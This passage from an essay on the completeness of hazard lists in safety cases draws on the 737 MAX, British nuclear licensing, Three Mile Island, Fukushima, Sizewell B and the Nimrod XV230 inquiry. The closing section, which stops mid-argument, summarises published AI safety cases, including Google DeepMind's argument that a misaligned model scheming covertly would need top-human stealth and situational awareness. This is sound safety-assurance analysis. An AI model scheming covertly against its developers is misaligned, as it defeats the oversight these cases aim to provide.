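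The hazard was therefore on the list and had been assessed, but Boeing left out the conditions in which pilots would have to deal with it. A checklist item requiring the developer to assess each hazard doesn't reveal such an omission. An argument would have to include a subclaim such as "pilots will correct the movement in time, whatever else is happening in the cockpit", and a reviewer could then ask what else might be happening.

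Writing the argument down might not have prevented the crashes. The reviewers might have accepted the subclaim because it agreed with industry guidelines. People can also treat an argument as paperwork, as they did with the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft. But if the case had included a written subclaim about pilots, the slow response in 2012 would at least have counted as evidence against the classification.

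The 737 MAX also shows how little protection the three Overarching Properties would give if the safety assessment were wrong. MCAS broadly did what its designers had specified. The specification may have been incomplete, because the regulations require a safe aircraft, and in that case the product lacked Intent. But discovering this before the crashes would have required a better safety assessment. DO-178C also depends on the assessment to set the software level, so if the assessors rate a catastrophic fault as major, the developer could have to meet 62 objectives instead of 71.

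### A test that doesn't depend on the diagram

Anyone can draw a checklist as a tree. Holloway and Graydon describe how researchers at the MITRE Corporation did this with DO-178B in 2005. The top-level claim was "DO-178B Software Considerations are taken into account", with a subclaim for each chapter from 2 to 9. For example, one was that the developer had carried out the software development process as planned. The subclaims may well cover that top-level claim completely. But the claim is about following a document, and someone would still need to argue that following it results in a safe aircraft.

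So a reader should start by checking that the top-level claim is about the system. The reader can then try two changes to the list:

1. Remove an item and ask how the parent claim could now be false even though the remaining subclaims are true.
2. Propose an item that isn't on the list and ask why the parent claim doesn't need it.

If the author has an argument, the case or a theory it cites should answer both questions. The first tests whether each item matters, and the second tests whether the list is complete. A list can do well on the first and badly on the second:

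| List | Remove an item | Propose another item |
|---|---|---|
| The father's four topics, without a theory | He can guess why each topic matters | He has no reason to accept or reject a fifth |
| DO-178C's six objectives for configuration management at Level D | Without problem reporting, people could find a fault and then forget about it | The text gives no reason why six are enough |
| The cut sets for the tank | Without {C, R}, the list misses the case where the controller and relay both fail | Rain doesn't belong, because the top event is about the pump |
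| The three Overarching Properties | Without Innocuity, nobody has to examine unused functions in a reused component | Security already falls under Intent if a stakeholder or regulator requires it |

Configuration management, in the second row, means keeping track of versions and changes. Holloway and Graydon explain well what could go wrong without each of its objectives. Such explanations show only that the items on a list are useful, though they make the list look well argued. To judge whether the list is complete, the reader needs an answer to the second question.

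The reason for leaving something out also has to be true. An author might reject rain because the top event is about the pump, but that doesn't help an owner who wants to prevent every kind of overflow. With the 737 MAX, a reviewer could have proposed that the simulator tests include the warnings a failed sensor would set off. The NTSB found that the safety assessment it reviewed didn't include those effects, so the reviewer would have found no reason there for leaving them out.

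## Nuclear licensing and the causes of accidents that analyses left out

British nuclear operators must list the faults that could start an accident, show how the plant would cope with each, and justify excluding any fault from the detailed analysis. Licensing in the United States and Japan also relied on lists of faults, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima show how such lists can go wrong.

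### How the British regulator assesses a safety case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, and every licence requires an adequate safety case. Inspectors judge the case using ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), last revised in January 2020. ONR published a draft replacement, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), in July. *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December as the target for the final version.

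The operator starts by listing initiating faults, which are events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a mistake in the control room. Three analyses follow:

- In a design basis analysis, the operator shows that the plant can withstand each listed fault under pessimistic assumptions.
- In a probabilistic safety analysis, the operator estimates how often different kinds of accident would happen.
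- In a severe accident analysis, the operator starts from a plant that is already badly damaged and looks for ways to limit the harm.

In the first, pessimistic analysis, the analyst has to assume that something in the safety systems also fails, that other equipment is out of service for maintenance, and that ordinary equipment doesn't help even if it probably would. The operator summarizes the results in a fault schedule, a table that links each fault to the protection against it. It resembles the table of threats and layers for the hosted model, but the draft principles require numbers in each row, including how often the fault occurs and how often it would still lead to harm with the protection in place.

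ONR inspectors examine only a sample of a safety case. How much they examine depends on the hazard, recent events at the site and their confidence in the operator's leadership and methods. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) similarly describes assessors in general as reviewing the developers' work without repeating it, though they may commission independent analyses.

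Sampling is better for finding wrong entries than missing ones. An inspector who checks 20 faults out of 400 may find that the operator handled three badly, but will notice a missing fault only if they have their own independent idea of what should be on the list. ONR therefore also tells inspectors to examine how the operator produced the list and look for evidence of imagination, wide expertise and independent review. They should also check for pressures such as tight budgets and deadlines. ONR treats these as possible common-cause failures of the process, because they can make many parts of a safety case incomplete at once.

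### What the fault list has to include

Rushby points out that nobody can examine everything that could go wrong, because the possibilities may be infinite and resources are finite. ONR requires a safety case to be "demonstrably complete for its intended purpose", but limits what the list of things that could go wrong has to include.

The operator must identify all initiating faults that could give anyone a significant dose of radiation or let a significant quantity of radioactive material escape. The search must be systematic, and other people must be able to check it. The search must cover every operating state, including shutdown and decommissioning, and every kind of cause, from equipment failure and human error to natural hazards and activities elsewhere on the site.

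Under the 2014 principles, a fault does not count as "significant", and an operator can ignore it, if it could give a person off the site no more than 0.01 millisieverts (mSv). In its consultation paper, ONR (2026) proposes raising this threshold to 0.1 mSv, and the threshold for workers from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. A fault that could give someone off the site 0.05 mSv would then no longer need to be on the list. This would do little harm, since people in Britain receive an average of about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources.

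The operator selects faults from this first list for the design basis analysis. It can leave out plant faults that occur less often than about once in 100,000 years and natural hazards that occur less often than once in 10,000 years. It still has to show by other methods that the risk from excluded faults is as low as reasonably practicable.

An operator could abuse the frequency limit by dividing a fault into several rarer ones. Suppose all the pipes of a certain type have one burst between them every 20,000 years. If the operator listed ten sections of pipe separately, each would burst once in 200,000 years, and all ten would fall below the limit. ONR forbids dividing similar faults to avoid the requirements.

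A more common danger is an honest mistake about frequency, because the completeness of the list depends on how accurate the frequency estimates are. An operator who thinks a flood of a certain height happens once in 50,000 years, when it really happens once in 1,000, will leave it off the list while following every rule.

The 2026 draft drops the word "demonstrably" but defines a complete safety case as one that considers all activities, modes of operation, faults, hazards, safety functions, safety measures and legal requirements. It also replaces the principles for particular hazards with general ones. ONR wants to avoid unintentionally prescribing methods, which is sensible for new reactor designs, but inspectors will have fewer reminders to ask about particular hazards.

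### How event trees and fault trees fit together

A probabilistic safety analysis, which American engineers call a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), combines the listed faults into an estimate of overall risk. For each initiating fault, the analyst draws an event tree, which branches forward in time according to whether each protection works. The analyst uses fault trees to calculate the probability of each branch.

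Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years on average. Two diesel generators should then start. Each fails one time in 50 for reasons of its own, and one time in 1,000 bad fuel from their shared tank stops both. A fault tree gives the chance that neither works:

- (0.02 × 0.02) + 0.001 = 0.0014

If neither works, batteries keep the cooling system running for eight hours. One time in ten, the grid isn't back by then. The event tree has three endings:

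| Does a diesel generator work? | Is the grid back in time? | How often | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Doesn't matter | Once in 20 years | Safe |
| No | Yes | Once in 16,000 years | Safe |
| No | No | Once in 140,000 years | Core damage |

The analyst does this for every initiating fault and adds up the frequencies of the endings that involve core damage. If two branches rely on the same equipment, the analyst has to combine their fault trees before calculating anything, as with the shared sensor in the tank example. Later stages estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how it would affect people.

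The three endings cover every possible outcome of this tree, but they don't cover every initiating fault. Suppose nobody has listed a flood that, once in 1,000 years, cuts off the grid for a week and disables both generators. This flood alone would damage the core about 140 times as often as the tree predicts.

### Completeness uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this problem completeness uncertainty. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (NUREG-1855, 2009, revised 2017) covers how much to trust a risk figure when making a decision. The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that come from lack of knowledge. Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of an input, such as how often a diesel generator fails to start. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something, such as how long a pump can run without cooling. Completeness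 uncertainty concerns whatever the risk assessment leaves out.

Some omissions are known. An analyst may have left out fires or periods of shutdown to save time, or left out a factor because, as the NRC noted in an early draft, there is no agreed method for including it. The analyst can then extend the assessment, or use a deliberately pessimistic estimate to show that the missing part is too small to matter. The regulator can also limit the decision to what the assessment covers. If an assessment omits shutdown, for example, the regulator might let the operator test some pumps less often while the reactor is running but keep the old schedule during shutdown.

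None of this works for an omission that nobody has recognized, but engineers can still provide safety margins and several layers of protection, and the operator can watch for surprises. The NRC includes a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the ways to deal with completeness uncertainty. Monitoring helps only if the missing cause produces minor incidents before a major one and somebody acts on them.

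### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

The dispute about completeness began with the first large probabilistic assessment of nuclear power, the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the study. His team drew event trees and fault trees for two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The study's executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites.

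Critics doubted that anyone could list every way a reactor might fail. They had a recent example in the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which a worker started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned through cables that served several safety systems. After pressure from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978.

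The Lewis group agreed with the critics that event trees and fault trees can never be complete in the mathematical sense. But it thought an analyst needs only reasonable assurance that whatever is missing adds little to the risk. Providing that assurance amounts to supporting a catch-all subclaim about every hazard not listed.

The study did not meet that standard. The group couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the study greatly understated their margin of error. It wasn't convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed. Even so, the group thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially for deciding which problems to work on first. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered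 the overall risk estimate reliable.

About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the pumps that fed water to its steam generators. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators believed the valve had closed, because the control room's indicator light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. They also concluded from another instrument that the system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

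The Reactor Safety Study had included small leaks of this kind. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that, on the study's figures, the industry should have expected such an accident in the more than 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. But licensing concentrated on a different cause, the sudden break of a large pipe. The Lewis group had already complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect what the study had found about small leaks and human error.

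The study covered operators' actions less well. Its analysts mostly treated human error as a failure to act, such as forgetting to open a valve. At Three Mile Island, however, trained operators misread the situation and cut back a safety system that was working.

Monitoring could have revealed this problem. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer recommended new instructions, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

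The study had identified small leaks as a major danger, but it had not foreseen the operators' response. Both facts fit the Lewis group's view that probabilistic assessment is more useful for finding weaknesses than for calculating a total risk.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site, and all three cores melted over the following days.

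Three official inquiries, one for Japan's parliament, one for its government and one by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), examined what the operator, TEPCO, and the regulators had expected:

| Cause or condition | Before the accident | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | Listed, with diesel generators as protection | The generators started |
| Tsunami | Listed, with a height of 3.1 m in the original design and about 6 m by 2009 | Up to about 15 m |
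| Long loss of all mains and generator power | A regulatory guide said that designers need not consider it | Lasted more than a week |
| Loss of batteries as well | Left out of accident planning | Happened at several reactors |

The hazards analysed for Fukushima Daiichi included a tsunami, but one lower than the wave that struck in 2011. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a large earthquake farther south than any on record could send a wave of up to 15.7 m to the site. Managers considered the calculation hypothetical and asked a professional society to study the question further. The regulator learned of the result four days before the tsunami.

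The official guide excluded a long power cut on the assumption that the power lines or the generators could be repaired soon. That assumption was reasonable for a storm or a mechanical fault, but not for a flood that destroyed the lines and the generators and covered the roads with debris. The government's inquiry found that TEPCO had based its plans for severe accidents on faults that start inside the plant, such as equipment failures and human error. TEPCO had considered tsunamis when deciding how high to build, but not when planning for damaged reactors.

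The ground around the four worst-affected reactors was 10 m above sea level. Once the water rose higher than that, it disabled several layers of protection together:

- It wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away from the reactors.
- It flooded most of the diesel generators, many of them in basements.
- It flooded electrical panels and batteries, so operators lost lighting and many of their instruments.

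The plant's generators were not all cooled the same way. Most relied on seawater pumps, but three were cooled by air and did not need the pumps. Two of these, which served reactors 2 and 4, stayed dry and could have run, but the flood ruined the electrical panels that connected them to the plant. The third was at reactor 6, where the ground was 3 m higher. It and its panel survived, and it supplied enough power to save reactors 5 and 6.

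The inquiries differed on whether the earthquake had damaged safety equipment at reactor 1 before the water arrived. The parliamentary commission would not rule it out, whereas the IAEA found no sign that the earthquake had damaged the main safety systems. If the commission's suspicion were right, the earthquake would be a second underestimated cause.

Britain's chief nuclear inspector concluded in 2011 that the known facts of the Fukushima accident had revealed no gaps in the scope or depth of ONR's principles. This is plausible, because the principles already required operators to consider floods. But a rule to design for a flood expected once in 10,000 years doesn't specify how high that flood would be. Written records cover only part of such a period, so any estimate of the height depends on geology and on judgement about earthquakes nobody has seen.

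### The software at Sizewell B

A software mistake can also defeat several layers at once. The main shutdown system at Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk that started up in 1995, runs on computers. It has four channels, so a random fault in one doesn't matter. But all four run the same software, so a programming mistake could make them fail together.

This was the American design that had led British engineers to put explicit arguments into safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that Bloomfield worked on how to assess the design's software for the nationalized electricity company.

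The regulator required the developers to show that they had worked to a very high standard. It also required people outside the development team to find independent reasons for confidence. Independent analysts used mathematical tools to compare about 100,000 lines of source code with the specification. Others checked that the code stored in the computers' memory matched the source code, in case the translation had introduced errors. A separate team ran tens of thousands of simulated emergencies.

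Without other evidence, it takes about 46,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure to be 99% confident in even the modest claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that good evidence about how engineers built a system reduces the testing needed. But the tests also have to resemble real emergencies, and engineers simulate only the emergencies they have listed.

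Sizewell B therefore has a second protection system, which uses magnetic components and no software. The operator first aimed to claim that the computers would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but later settled for once in 1,000. Suppose the operator wants no listed fault to go unprotected more than once in a million years. For a fault that happens once in 1,000 years, the computers are enough on their own. A fault that happens once in ten years requires protection that fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. The two systems together can meet that requirement if the simpler one independently stops 99% of the faults the computers miss.

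The second system covers only the more frequent faults, those expected more than about once in 1,000 years. If analysts wrongly classified a frequent fault as rare, there might be no backup for that fault if the software failed. The second system makes safety depend less on the software being correct, but safety still depends on the accuracy of the frequencies in the fault list.

Under its present principles, ONR generally does not accept a claim that a system relying on redundant or diverse parts will fail less than once in 100,000 demands, because a shared cause might disable all the parts. For a complex or novel system, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. An operator who needs greater reliability has to provide at least two independent safety measures. These limits are a matter of judgement, and they work like an allowance for shared causes that nobody has listed.

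### Whether margins and diverse protection can replace a complete list

The Onagawa plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and a wave of about 13 m reached it. Its builders had put it nearly 15 m above the sea. The ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake, but the main site stayed just above the water and all three reactors shut down safely. The margin in height worked without the builders having to predict that particular earthquake, but it protected only against water, and they chose it because tsunamis were on their list of hazards.

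Other safeguards depend less on knowing the cause. A reactor shuts down when pressure or temperature goes too high, whatever made it rise. After Three Mile Island, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could respond to the plant's condition without first working out what had happened. ONR similarly argues that, in severe accidents, many different faults lead to a small number of damaged states, so engineers can design measures for those states. A list of ways a core can lose cooling is much shorter than a list of reasons it might, so an analyst has a better chance of completing it.

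This is the best argument that protection can replace part of the list. ONR applies it by requiring operators of the most hazardous plants to consider that their other analyses "may be incorrect or incomplete". Operators must not dismiss a severe accident state only because they think it is rare. They must also look for cliff edges, where a slightly worse event would have much worse consequences. At Fukushima, such a check could have examined what would happen if water rose above 10 m, without requiring agreement on how often that would happen.

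Protection against damaged states can still fail for a reason nobody considered. The air-cooled generators protected against the loss of seawater pumps until the panels flooded. To rely on a second layer of protection, the operator has to list what the two layers share, including power, location, instruments and people. This list is shorter than a list of all possible accidents, but an omission can be just as serious. ONR suggests keeping simple, flexible equipment away from the site. The distance removes many shared causes of failure without anyone having to identify them. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable equipment for extreme events.

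Operators sometimes answer doubts about completeness by pointing to layers of protection. EDF Energy's *PCSR*, a safety report for the UK EPR reactor design, follows its list of initiating events with a section headed "Justification of the comprehensiveness of fault protection", which covers defence in depth and lines of defence. Such an argument can show that the plant would survive many faults that aren't on the list, but it can't show that the list is complete or how much risk the missing faults add.

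Suppose unlisted faults would damage a core once in 1,000 years, and safety margins and diverse protection stop nine out of ten of them. The frequency falls to once in 10,000 years, which is a large improvement but still a hundred times higher than a target of once in a million years. Nobody can measure the "nine out of ten" for unidentified faults either. Margins and diverse protection therefore mainly reduce the risk from omitted causes. They can replace a list of causes only where they work whatever the cause, and an operator who claims this has to show that the cause couldn't also disable the protection.

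## What inquiries and reviews found in written safety cases

ONR encourages its inspectors to read the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, because nuclear safety cases can fail in the same ways. The aircraft's safety case was only about a year old and listed the hazard that caused the accident.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, entered a compartment in the lower fuselage and caught fire on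 a hot-air duct.

Three design changes over about twenty years made this possible. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor, British Aerospace, added an air-conditioning unit in about 1979, which kept the duct in use throughout a flight. It then added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from Britain's military aviation regulator, considers it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. A valve released excess fuel and the duct carried hot air, both as designed. An analyst who asked only how each part could fail would have had no reason to list this accident.

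British regulations had required a safety case for military aircraft since September 2002. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the work. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified". For many of these, the company only vaguely recommended further work. The two groups overlapped (the fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both), so between 40% and 70% of the hazards were unfinished. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had deliberately not told its customer how much work remained.

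The project team then judged the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the analysis had graded an explosion in this compartment "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The list of hazards was complete in one respect, since it included a fire started by the duct, but H73 was not properly assessed.

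The safety case also described an aircraft that differed from the real one:

| What the safety case stated | What was true | What could have revealed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fire detection and suppression protected the compartment | The compartment had neither | An inspection of the aircraft |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was in use throughout the flight | A conversation with the crew |
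| Insulation kept the outside of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places | An inspection of the aircraft |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Leaks were much more common | Maintenance records |

The leak rate was easy to check. At that rate, a fleet that flew 10,000 hours a year would have such a leak about once a century, so a few leaks recorded in a maintenance log would refute it. Claiming fire suppression that did not exist did more damage than an ordinary mistake because, as *MASSC Issue 3* points out, it could discourage people from thinking further about fire.

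The hazard list also left out the danger that fuel from the overflow valve, just in front of the compartment, would run back along the outside of the fuselage and get in through the joints. This omission would have been harder to notice, but earlier flights had already shown that fuel could leave the valve during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft farther back.

### Three organisations with one assumption

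Three organisations handled the safety case, but the two that could have caught BAE Systems' mistakes added almost no protection. The project team gave the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of the reports.

All three organisations also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because conditions had changed. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to an oil and gas conference, says the air force used the aircraft more heavily from the late 1990s and kept postponing its retirement. Fuel leaks had come to seem normal. In November 2004, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the inquiry thought should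 have been a "wake up call".

The people who knew the Nimrod aircraft best had little part in preparing its safety case. According to ONR's extracts from the inquiry, crews at the Nimrods' base did not know the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

Haddon-Cave blamed the Ministry of Defence as well as individuals at all three organisations. Between 1998 and 2006 the ministry repeatedly reorganised the support of its aircraft, and its logistics branch had a goal of cutting costs by 20% in five years. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, a copy of the inquiry's chapter on this period, describes how safety stopped being the top priority just as an ageing fleet needed more attention.

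Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the accident. This is plausible for H73, which was already on the list. For the overflow valve, he knew which compartment to examine, while the people preparing the safety case had to consider the whole aircraft. Still, the relevant incidents were in the records, so a careful search would have had a good chance of finding the route.

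### Forty-five fallacies in three safety cases

The Nimrod safety case became famous because of an accident, so it may be worse than most. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined safety cases not chosen because of an accident. The researchers found eight publicly available arguments and selected three that non-experts could follow. One was for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, one was for a radioactive waste store in Swiss clay, and one was a preliminary study for the whole of European airspace.

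Two of the researchers read each argument separately and marked any reasoning they thought faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on which of their objections were justified:

| Safety case | What they read | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical spacing of aircraft | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Swiss waste store | 22 pages of prose | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
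| Whole European airspace | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common fault in the vertical-spacing case was evidence that did not support the claim above it, with 16 instances. For example, the case gave four premises for the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of them were only that someone had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the training is any good. Fifteen of the 16 instances involved the same inference, so the errors were less varied than the count suggests. Reviewer A stopped marking this inference after the first few instances, which explains part of the disagreement between the reviewers.

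Five of the 45 fallacies were omissions of key evidence, two of them in the Swiss case. According to that case, a panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse, but a critic could object that the panel had wrongly rejected some. Greenwell and colleagues recommend naming some of the rejected scenarios and explaining why the panel rejected them. A reader could then disagree with a particular exclusion, which is impossible if the document contains only the accepted scenarios.

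Two more fallacies, both in the whole-airspace case, also involved omissions, a fault that Greenwell and colleagues call fallacious composition. One argument was that the airspace was safe because each region was safe, but it did not cover what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

Both reviewers noticed the two fallacies of composition, but each of the five omissions of evidence was noticed by only one of them. This may be because a list of regions prompts a reader to ask about the borders between them, whereas a missing piece of evidence may leave no such prompt. Seven examples are too few to establish this or to give a useful capture-recapture estimate. For omissions of evidence, the simple formula divides by the number that both reviewers noticed, which is zero, so it gives no upper limit on how many they both missed.

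The two cases in GSN had far more fallacies per page than the one in prose. The cases had different authors and subjects, and both air traffic cases were preliminary, so this difference doesn't show that diagrams cause bad reasoning. Diagrams may also make bad reasoning easier to see.

Greenwell and colleagues examined whether the conclusions of three safety cases followed from the evidence, not whether the systems were safe. Their results are good evidence that real safety cases contain visible gaps, but provide no estimate of how many hazards the three cases left out.

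### Whether reviewers notice a missing branch

There is little direct evidence about how often reviewers notice a missing subclaim. Greenwell and colleagues announced controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for fallacies with and without the group's list of 33 common types. Such trials would measure whether the list helps, but a reviewer could do well by recognizing bad reasoning without noticing a missing hazard.

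In a 1978 psychology experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The 93 people who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to the seventh branch.

Another 29 people saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed about 39% of failures. If the second group had fully noticed what was missing, they would have added that 39% to "all other problems", bringing it to about 47%. They gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

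The result is a reason to doubt that a catch-all entry will remind reviewers of what a list omits, and another reason for reviewers to write down hazards themselves before they read the author's list. The evidence is indirect, because a car is simpler than a nuclear plant and the participants were estimating frequencies, not reviewing an argument.

The evidence about notation is mostly opinion and experience. In an article that Haddon-Cave quoted with approval, Tim Kelly, who works on GSN at York, warned of "the illusion of pictures", in which complex, colourful diagrams make authors and readers overconfident. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams that covered a whole wall. But a diagram can also show at once that a claim has no support, which a reader could miss in 200 pages of prose. Both effects are plausible, and it would take a trial to measure which is larger.

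There is also little evidence about defeaters. The safety case for RobotCorp's coding agent shows that a team can find many doubts about its own argument and still overlook important ones, but no second team worked without defeaters for comparison. A better test would be to remove known subclaims from real safety cases, give the cases to several groups of reviewers, and count how many gaps each group found with prose, with diagrams and with instructions to write defeaters.

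Software might make some of the checking cheaper. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, note that people review safety arguments by hand, which requires expensive expertise. Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, in *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, consider arguments that a developer followed the process in a standard such as DO-178C. A program can compare such an argument with the standard and report missing evidence. But Ul Muram and colleagues acknowledge that arguments about process can't ensure that the evidence is sufficient for the claim.

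### Leveson's objection to arguing for safety

In a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification, Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued that asking people to argue for a system's safety encourages confirmation bias. They look for evidence that the system is safe and interpret ambiguous evidence as support. The designers already have reasons for believing in their design, so another argument in its favour adds little. In her view, safety engineers find flaws because they approach a design with the opposite attitude from the people who created it. She therefore proposed that they try to show that the system is unsafe.

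Haddon-Cave similarly complained that many safety cases were "self-fulfilling prophesies", which argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining how its hazards might make it unsafe. Confirmation bias helps explain why the Nimrod team rated H73 "Tolerable" and why nobody questioned a fire suppression system that did not exist. It explains the unfinished entries less well, since they look more like the result of haste. An instruction to show that the Nimrod was unsafe would also have done little good if QinetiQ had still not read the reports.

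Defenders of safety cases generally accept that the bias exists and try to counteract it without giving up the positive argument. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the organisation that uses the equipment write them, and rename them "Risk Cases". Kelly wanted one person to develop the argument and another, with the necessary skill, to challenge it. ONR advises inspectors to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe", and warns that when authors use expert judgement to fill a gap in the evidence, that judgement usually favours the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby have reviewers attach defeaters, which are specific doubts about the argument.

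A stronger reply is that Leveson's proposal needs the same side-claim about completeness as eliminative argumentation. A team's failure to show that a system is unsafe is a reason to operate it only if the team would probably have found any serious danger. Greenwell and colleagues likewise call it a fallacy to conclude that a claim is true because nobody has evidence against it, unless people have searched thoroughly enough for that evidence. Trying to show danger may still produce better evidence for the side-claim.

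Leveson's objection still applies to a safety case whose authors write the defeaters themselves. They can choose doubts they already know how to answer, and the finished document will look as if it had survived a severe test. Having outsiders write the defeaters would reduce this danger if their success depended on finding problems and they had enough time and access.

Accident reports cannot settle this dispute. Advocates can say that the Nimrod safety case failed because it was done badly, and critics can answer that a method people often apply badly is a poor method. To test this, researchers would have to give comparable teams the same system, ask some to argue that it is safe and others that it is unsafe, and compare the hazards they find. Until then, the sensible course is to have different people argue each side, with those arguing that the system is unsafe starting before the others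 have finished.

### What a reader can find and what needs a new search

A reader can find some omissions from the document alone. They can count the unfinished hazards, look for claims without evidence, and check whether each piece of evidence concerns the claim above it. If the author divided a claim by region or component, the reader can look for a subclaim about how the parts interact. ONR also warns about assumptions that are later treated as facts. For example, an author may assume early in a safety case that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and later rely on this as if it had been shown. A reader who compares the two passages can see that the assumption was never supported, even without knowing how far apart the systems are.

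This kind of reading needs patience more than knowledge of the system. It would have been enough to stop the Nimrod safety case, because at least 40% of the hazards in BAE Systems' reports were open, which was a good reason not to sign.

Reviewers can find other errors only by comparing the document with the system. The statement about fire suppression in the Nimrod would have looked reasonable to a careful reader who had never seen the compartment. Reviewers therefore need access to the equipment, its records and the people who use it, and should first check the statements that make a serious hazard seem harmless.

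A hazard that nobody has listed may leave no trace in the safety case, so finding it requires a new hazard analysis, preferably by people who use a different method and have not read the existing list. For the Nimrod, walking around the aircraft and asking where escaping fuel could go was more likely to reveal the route from the valve to the duct than an FMEA of the two parts.

An author can make some of these omissions easier to find by recording which hazards the team considered and rejected, which parts of the system it did not examine, and which incident records it searched. If the Nimrod safety case had listed the incidents its authors reviewed, a maintenance engineer could have noticed that the fuel overflows were missing.

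Visible gaps also suggest hidden ones, because a team too rushed to finish its entries was probably too rushed to search properly. The absence of visible gaps is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing. The Swiss safety case had only two fallacies in 22 pages. Its authors claimed that the clay would remain stable enough for ten million years, but neither reviewer knew enough geology to tell whether the authors had overlooked a process that could disturb it.

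## How published AI safety cases list the routes to harm

Outside reviewers have examined two published arguments that an AI model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative. In 2025, Google DeepMind named two abilities a model would need to cause such harm and argued that its model lacked at least one of them. In February 2026, Anthropic described eight routes to harm and argued that they represented the others well enough. Neither company claimed to have listed every route, so each needed another way to cover the rest.

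### Google DeepMind's argument from two abilities

Mary Phuong and colleagues wrote the Google DeepMind case, which is about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It deals with covert scheming by a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

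- Top-level claim: the model, as deployed, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.
  - First premise: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness. Support: a comparison with human employees, and expert opinion.
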